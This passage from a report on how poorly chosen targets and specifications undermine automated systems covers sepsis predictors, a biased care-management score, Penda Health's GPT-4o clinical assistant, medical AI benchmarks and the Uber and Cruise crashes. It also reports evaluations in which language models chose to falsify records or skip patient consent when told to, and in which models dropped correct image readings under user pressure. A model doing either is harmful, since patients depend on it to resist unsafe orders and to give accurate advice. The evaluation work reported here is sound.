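Before staff acted, the model did no better than guessing. Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, because information about the answer gets into the inputs. An order for a blood culture, for example, shows that a doctor already suspects an infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

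Leakage explains only part of the fall, because any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough guide, more than half of the Epic model's drop would have happened without leakage. The method may also have lowered the figures, because it used each patient's highest score in the period counted, and a shorter period gives fewer chances of a high score. Whatever the cause, neither model could pick out the patients with sepsis before hospital staff suspected it.

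Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. In one before-and-after study, the odds of death from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues think that result may be seriously biased. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve.

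Better evidence comes from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, which randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with alerts that went to both doctors and pharmacists. Flagged patients received antibiotics significantly faster than those whose alerts stayed hidden, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. An alert can evidently help even if it predicts poorly. If a doctor already half suspects sepsis, the alert may prompt her to decide or the pharmacist to prepare the antibiotics. A target based on what staff recognise does less harm in that case than when the aim is to find patients nobody has noticed.

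### The revised model

Epic began developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. Hospitals can also retrain the new model on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

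Sepsis-3 is a better target than a billing code because it requires evidence that the patient's organs are failing. But it also requires a suspected infection, which a computer has to infer from the record. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected if the record showed a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated has neither, and so counts as a patient without sepsis, like the 20 missed patients in the earlier example. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

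In tests on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned the new sepsis model to their own patients, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. With both models set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the original. The new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture were counted.

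This reduces the weakness that Kamran and colleagues found, but staff still get many false alarms. Per 1,000 visits at Michigan, the new model would flag about 190 patients and catch 25 of 41 sepsis cases. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, it would flag about 80 and catch 21 of 35. These counts leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, for whom the model gives no reliable score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases.

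The alerts may also have influenced the test. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the computer's definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model replaced the old one, which is some evidence against this effect, but the old model's alerts could already have had the same effect.

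Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians its scores. They compared three definitions of sepsis over 198,494 visits. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.85 under the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis (3,881 cases), and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules (2,366 cases). The same scores for the same patients can therefore look better or worse depending on which official definition a hospital adopts.

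It is less clear whether the revised model still relies on what staff have already done. Dutta and colleagues conclude that its performance did not fall significantly when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, this holds for scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics. Results were mixed when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still far better than 0.47, while the proportion of high scores that were right rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

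A model can also rank patients well over a whole stay but be much less useful hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one when judged by each patient's highest score. When they checked each hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly test is closer to what doctors and nurses experience, because they receive alerts during the stay.

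Even a correct alert may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and recommended when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians who know the survey is about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a ward. But if their answers are roughly right, a model that predicts Sepsis-3 onset two hours ahead meets its specification but alerts clinicians after the best time to start antibiotics.

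### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and studied it in five hospitals. Clinicians who receive a TREWS alert can confirm that they have evaluated the patient. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports these figures and a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. The two reductions imply that about 14 in 100 patients died when the alert was confirmed within three hours, compared with about 18 in 100 when it was not.

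This observational study does not prove that the TREWS alerts saved lives, because nobody assigned patients to a quick or a slow response. Some accounts treat it as proof, such as Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), who write in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients who waited longer may have had smaller or overwhelmed care teams, which could have harmed them with or without an alert. Both groups also had alerts, so comparing them cannot show how patients would have done without TREWS. MetroHealth's randomised comparison is better suited to that question.

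TREWS may well be the better system. Its developers involved nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes this as a major reason for its success. It also notes that the two systems differ in their training data, prediction targets, settings and institutional support. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference in performance comes from the target. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared TREWS, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

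### Cost in place of need

American health systems also use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used commercial score at a large teaching hospital, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically considered patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent.

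The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a plausible substitute for need because sick people usually need more care, insurers record every payment, and hospitals hope such programmes will save money. Race was not among the inputs, and the score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

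Black patients, however, were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3 per cent, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year, with more emergency visits and dialysis but less surgery and specialist care. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending to obstacles such as poverty and transport, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust them. The model correctly predicted that a Black patient would cost less than an equally ill White patient, and so gave the Black patient a lower score.

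To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Researchers trained new models that differed only in their target. When the target was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients with the top 3 per cent of risk scores were Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7 per cent were. The change made the model only a little worse at identifying high-cost patients, since the group selected by conditions accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, against 16.5 per cent for the group selected by cost.

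The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

### What a better target can fix

Changing the target worked well for the care-management score because the hospital's records already contained a better one, so the developers could keep the same data and type of model. Testing the score's accuracy on its original target would never have revealed the problem, because the score predicted cost well. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health.

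A count of chronic conditions probably still understates the needs of people who have trouble getting care, though by less than cost does. A condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, and these people will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs. The sepsis models have the same problem, because an untreated patient's record lacks the orders that would identify the illness. One remedy is for doctors to review complete records, including those of untreated patients. Wong and colleagues describe manual review as the standard for judging automated labels, but it would be slow and expensive for hundreds of thousands of hospital stays, and reviewers can miss signs that nobody wrote down.

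A better target also can't make up for missing inputs. Even with perfect labels, a sepsis model can learn little if the record contains no useful sign of the illness until a nurse notices that the patient is confused. The hospital also still has to decide what it is trying to achieve. If the target combines health with cost, the hospital must choose how much weight to give each, which means deciding whom the programme should serve.

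Even an accurate measure of need might select the wrong people for a care-management programme. The sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones an extra nurse would help most, and some may already be getting all the care that could benefit them. If the aim is to do the most good with limited places, the right target is how much the programme would help each patient. Records can't show this directly, because each patient either joined the programme or did not. The AI Clinician had the same problem, because records didn't show how patients would have responded to doses they were not given. A hospital with more eligible patients than places could allocate some places at random and compare the results, which would show who benefits and provide a better target for the next model.

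## Language-model assistants in clinics

The developers of the sepsis and care-management scores each chose one quantity for their model to predict, but a general language model has no such single target. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, then to give answers that graders rate highly. A clinic adds a prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each case. Researchers judge the answers by rubrics, which describe what a good answer should contain. The training, prompt and rubrics together serve as the specification, but they come from different people and may conflict.

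The operational domain of a language-model assistant in a clinic is anything a patient or doctor may type. Nobody can test more than a small part of it, and the untested part includes emergencies. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a widely used consumer health tool may fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

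The breadth also has an advantage. The drip program had no input for swollen legs, but a nurse can mention them in a note, and a language model may well advise caution with fluid even if its prompt never mentions legs. The model can follow many intentions that its designers left unstated, because people expressed them in the text it learned from. But nobody has a list of the intentions it will follow, so a clinic has to discover them case by case.

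### When AI Consult interrupts

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most of the patients. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its record software. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from a national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent, though Penda was also working on quality in other ways. The trees helped only with the conditions they covered, so Penda turned to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to check every visit.

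The resulting tool, AI Consult, runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes one part of the record, the software sends the model everything written so far, with a prompt for that part. The five parts are vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, and treatment. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green puts a tick on the screen. Yellow shows a bell, which the clinician may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

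The tool comments on what the clinician has already written, so she forms a view before she sees its advice. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that this order may protect independent judgement better than starting from a fluent account by the AI.

AI Consult can also advise a clinician to go back to the patient for information missing from the record, whereas the AI Clinician could only recommend a dose. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. AI Consult showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

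The prompt describes each colour in words, with examples, and the model judges which description fits rather than using a numerical threshold to decide when to interrupt. For a diagnosis, red means a serious mismatch with the findings or a missing critical diagnosis, and yellow means the diagnosis broadly fits but needs more support.

Instructions of this kind can contradict one another without anyone noticing. If a patient has trouble breathing and the record lacks a breathing rate or blood-oxygen reading, one rule in the published prompt calls for a yellow alert and another calls for red. The prompt also includes an example of a coughing four-year-old with no recorded breathing rate, marked red, which may lead the model to choose red for similar children. A programmer could trace which rule takes effect in ordinary software, but with a language model Penda can find out only by testing cases,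 and the result may change with the wording of the note.

One published case shows the difference between what the prompt specifies and what it leaves to the model. A clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis in a vomiting child aged two and a half. The blood test showed anaemia, which she had not listed. The prompt explicitly requires a red alert for a missing diagnosis of anaemia, and the model issued one. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. The child also tested negative for streptococcus, a common bacterial cause of tonsillitis, but the alert did not flag the original diagnosis as doubtful. That diagnosis may have been right, since other bacteria can cause tonsillitis, but a careful colleague would probably have asked about it.

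### Revising the thresholds in use

The first version of Penda's assistant, released in February 2024, gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. For the second version, Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda instead ran the check each time the clinician left a field.

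Penda set the thresholds mostly by rewriting the prompt, adding examples so that missing vital signs would trigger red alerts. In early tests, the model also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues say these requests for more history were not unreasonable, but meeting them all would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. The final prompt is therefore a compromise between good history-taking and the number of interruptions clinicians would tolerate.

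Other problems appeared only in use. In testing, acknowledging one red alert set off another check before the clinician had finished typing, and that check could produce another alert. Clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick. The tool became too slow to help when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers reworked it until answers took under three seconds on average. Clinicians also reported that the tool called for tests that Penda's clinics could not do.

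At first, many clinicians did not act on the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits in which any part was still red at its last check. For comparison, it also ran the tool silently for clinicians without access. In the first month, the share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each site to coach colleagues and showed users how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20 per cent among users and stayed at 40 per cent among the others.

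Penda had a good reason to push clinicians to use the tool, but it ranked them on the colour of the last alert, which is only a proxy for better care. A clinician can improve her score without treating anyone differently. If an alert prompts her to check for neck stiffness, she can examine the child's neck or type that it is soft without examining it, and the ranking rewards both responses equally.

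### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda had randomly assigned about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use AI Consult from the end of January to mid-April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, with 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the other. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written record without knowing which group each came from. They used five-point scales, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main analysis began in March, after the first month of familiarisation. The reductions that Korom and colleagues report imply roughly these error rates:

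| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The result for tests was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, but the other results remained significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the random assignment and blinded ratings make the comparison fairly convincing as a measure of what clinicians wrote down.

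The ratings are weaker evidence of what clinicians did than of what they wrote, because the raters could see only what had been typed. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. If two clinicians ask a patient the same questions and only one records the answers, the other will appear to have made an error. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two Nigerian clinics that was designed to avoid this problem. Doctors at the clinics examined and treated the same patients as the health workers before judging the workers' plans, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

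The rating scales are specifications too, and their wording affects the result. On the scale for tests, leaving out a useful test scores 1 or 2, but ordering unjustified tests scores 3 or 4. Over-testing therefore never counts as an error in the table, and a tool could have lowered the error rate by persuading clinicians to order more tests, whether or not they were justified. Korom and colleagues partly guarded against this with a separate checklist that included unjustified tests. No failure on that checklist was more common with AI Consult.

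The colours matched the doctors' ratings fairly well for diagnosis and treatment, but had no clear relation to errors for tests. Doctors found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, 54 per cent of those that ended in yellow and 34 per cent of those that ended in green. A busy clinician could easily take the green tick as approval. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this tendency "AI omission trust" and argue that it may be harder to counter than automation bias, because the clinician has no recommendation to examine. They propose this as a hypothesis, which the Penda study did not test.

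The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Korom and colleagues gave the same form to two newer OpenAI models, the models agreed with the doctors at least as well as the doctors agreed with one another on whether the history contained an error. But the ratings from one of them, GPT-4.1, showed a 22 per cent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 per cent in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because one language model was grading notes that clinicians had revised in response to another.

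### What happened to the patients

Among patients in the 2025 study who answered a follow-up call, 3.8 per cent of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 per cent of patients did not answer. Patients' opinions are also an imperfect measure of good treatment. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

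A larger test of outcomes followed between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the group with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the group without it.

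After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval: 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, which can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group and 9 per cent of those in the other group. The trial could reliably have detected only a halving of the failure rate, and co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a small one.

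As in the earlier study, the notes improved. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes higher in the AI group. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and partly in another 57 per cent. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72 per cent. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial offered no incentives to use the tool. Clinicians still made the decisions, which protected patients from bad alerts but also meant that patients missed some of the benefit of good ones.

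Malnutrition is a useful test of whether written instructions change care. The prompt published with the 2025 study requires clinicians to list malnutrition as a diagnosis if a child's measurements show it. Among young children in the trial who were eligible for referral to a nutritionist, clinicians diagnosed malnutrition in 38 per cent with the tool and 36 per cent without it. Even with the tool, most of these children left without the required diagnosis, either because the model did not raise the alert or because clinicians did not act on it.

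Advice that follows clinical guidelines can still be unsafe. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 records from Penda's clinics from mid-2024, before the second version of the assistant. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases, yet the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the first version had found none. At a rate of 7.8 per cent we would expect about eight, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards of harm.

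### Reminding a model about patient safety

AI Consult's prompt is long and specific. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested the effect of a single general sentence. They gave 20 language models the role of a hospital staff member doing a routine task and asked them to do something unsafe. The preprint *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as going ahead without a patient's consent, prescribing opioids without an assessment, falsifying records and overriding an order not to resuscitate. The model had to choose among four actions, two that carried out the unsafe request and two that were safe, such as obtaining consent or asking a senior colleague.

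The researchers produced 501 of the 601 cases from 50 templates of their own and based the other 100 on real discharge records. In one of those 100 cases, the record lists a doctor's visit and blood tests as due within a week, but the model is asked to arrange neither, to reduce workload. Some versions added pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. Some also included a reminder to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

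Across more than ten million answers, the reminder reduced the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent. The share fell from 10.6 to 7.2 per cent in the invented cases and from 46.6 to 24.5 per cent in those from discharge records. The overall figures depend on the mix of cases, and an even split between the two types would have given about 29 per cent without the reminder and 16 per cent with it.

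Added pressure made much less difference. In the discharge cases without a reminder, models chose a harmful action 44.4 per cent of the time when given a plain request and 48.6 per cent of the time under the most effective kind of pressure.

The models had presumably learned that patients need to consent to treatment, and none of the unsafe requests depended on obscure medicine. But each prompt explicitly asked the model to complete the task and did not mention patient safety. A good nurse knows that patient safety overrides completing the task. The model's training favours both following instructions and avoiding harm, without a written rule for every conflict between them. Reminding the model that patient safety matters supplies that rule for the case at hand. Eyal Klang, who worked on the study, also says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an account of other research, that models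 can treat confident medical language as true by default. An instruction written like an ordinary hospital note may therefore pass as ordinary practice, which would help explain why the discharge cases went so badly.

An earlier Mount Sinai experiment on false information fits this explanation. Language models elaborated on made-up diseases, test results or symptoms in up to 83 per cent of simulated cases (Medical Economics, 2025). A one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced the errors (*AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

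The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the reminder's benefit. The reminder's instruction to verify or escalate came close to naming the right answer, because the safe options included checking an allergy and asking for guidance. Every case also contained an unsafe request, so the experiment could not measure how often the reminder would lead a model to delay a sound instruction. A hospital that used the reminder might get many needless queries.

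The final version of the study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that the safety reminder helped 19 of the 20 models, and that the study does not estimate the risk from systems in use. The researchers also put the same question to a model ten times, and all ten answers fell in the same category in only 80.4 per cent of these sets of ten. Some of the inconsistent sets included both safe and harmful choices, so a hospital that tests each case once could easily miss a dangerous answer.

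### Rubrics and what they count

Prompts give a model instructions, and rubrics define which answers count as good. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total.

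If the man on apixaban from the Utah example asked a chatbot about his sore knee and mentioned his dark stools, a doctor writing the rubric might give 10 points for telling him to seek urgent care, and 20 points in total for advice on the knee, a warning about ibuprofen and clear language (these figures are invented). An answer that did everything except tell him to seek urgent care would score 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent. That is higher than the 60 per cent average of OpenAI's o3, the best model at the benchmark's release. An omission loses only the points for that criterion, so a model can offset a dangerous omission by meeting several minor criteria. If the doctor had not thought of bleeding when writing the rubric, the answer would lose no points for the omission.

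The NOHARM benchmark, from researchers at Stanford and Harvard, counts it as harm when a model leaves out an important action, as well as when it recommends a harmful one. It uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors consulted specialists. Experts rated how much each of more than 4,000 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test, would help or harm the patient. The researchers attribute about three quarters of the errors to omission. PPC Land (2026) reports that across 31 models, severe harm occurred in up to 22.2 per cent of cases. The best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40, though newer models may do better.

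NOHARM's approach suits medicine better, because good advice about a patient's knee doesn't make up for missing a bleed. But its list of actions also comes from experts reading a written case. If the case omits a patient's swollen legs, a model that never suggests looking at them may lose no marks. Both benchmarks test whether a model responds well to the information it receives, which is only part of what a clinic needs.

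A high score also leaves the rest of the system untested. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (2026) notes that most clinical safety benchmarks test a single model used in a single way. They do not cover Penda's prompt, the speed of the answers or whether clinicians ignore red alerts. They may also miss how a model behaves when someone argues with it. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes tests in which a confident user disputed a correct reading of a medical image. GPT-4.1 abandoned its answer in 59 per cent of trials, and a user posing as a senior doctor was especially effective. Current models may resist better, but asking each question only once would not show whether they do.

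GPT-4o, the model in AI Consult, scored only 32 per cent on HealthBench. Penda chose it partly for its speed, because clinicians need the advice before the patient leaves. The tool's design lets Penda switch to a stronger model without changing the prompt, but the new model might make different assumptions about intentions the prompt leaves unstated. Penda would therefore have to test the whole tool again, including whether it still gives the alerts that GPT-4o gave without being told to.

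## Failures of automated driving in traffic

A clinician at Penda could read a red alert and disagree with it, but in a driverless car no one checks the software's output before the car acts on it, so an error can become a dangerous movement within a second or two. Burton and colleagues divide the work of such a car into sensing, understanding, decision and action. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect data. Software uses the data to work out which road users are nearby and where they are heading, then chooses a manoeuvre, and the brakes, engine and steering carry it out. A car may hit someone because its software interpreted the scene wrongly, or because it interpreted the scene correctly but followed a bad rule. The two faults often occur together, and they need different repairs.

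### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), notes that the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

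Uber wanted the car to avoid people wherever they were, and expected the operator to deal with whatever the software could not yet handle. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no set goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but could still predict from a person's movement that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

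Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its past positions. It changed its classification of Herzberg again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the left lane and stationary |
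| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is the best-known detail of the case, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and a better rule for pedestrians would not have applied to her. Keeping her past positions would have been more useful, because they showed an object moving sideways towards the car's lane, however the software classified it. Uber made that change after the crash.

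The unstable classification was a failure of understanding. Burton and colleagues describe a similar failure in a hypothetical classifier whose output changes between two nearly identical video frames. The design choice to discard past positions made each change of classification far more damaging. In ISO's terms, the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and it triggered a specification insufficiency in how the system handled past positions.

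Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed 42 metres to stop from about 20 metres per second, covering 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 after that. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane. A correct prediction at that moment would have been just early enough for the car to stop. A second later, with 28 metres left, the car could no longer stop within Uber's limits.

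The software finally placed Herzberg in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car didn't brake. Uber had worried that false alarms could make a test car brake violently for no reason, so it specified a one-second delay, called action suppression, whenever avoiding a crash would require braking harder than the permitted limit. During that second, the software checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator could take over, but the system didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun.

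If the danger remained after the delay, the system braked as hard as Uber allowed, provided this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had not specified hard braking just to make a collision less severe, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact. Police calculated that the car could decelerate at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Braking that hard from 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car just short of Herzberg if the brakes had responded instantly. Brakes take a moment to respond, so the car might still have hit her, but far more slowly.

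The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a failure to guard against complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. Uber instructed operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but they had to do this for long periods while the car usually drove itself without trouble. According to Streetsblog (2019), Uber had reduced its crews from two people per car to one five months before the crash.

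Uber had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator was therefore the main safeguard for everything the specification omitted, including people who did not behave as the system predicted from the class it had assigned them. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available again, allowed its own system to brake hard to reduce the force of a collision, and went back to using two operators.

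### Cruise and the pullover manoeuvre

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed at an intersection against the signal, passed in front of a Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

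Cruise (2024) published a report by its lawyers that includes a partly redacted analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. Engineers call the car's target state a "minimal risk condition". Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

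Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible. A car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Franciscans had already complained about stranded robotaxis. Cruise's specification based the response on what the car had hit and which part of the car was involved. It required an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person. But the software misclassified this collision as a side impact, which called for a less severe response in which the car moved to the outermost lane before stopping.

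The software wrongly placed the woman at the side of the car. Just before impact, the lidar sensors it relied on could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The map also contained an error. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have let it stay, but someone had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the car's position as a stopping place.

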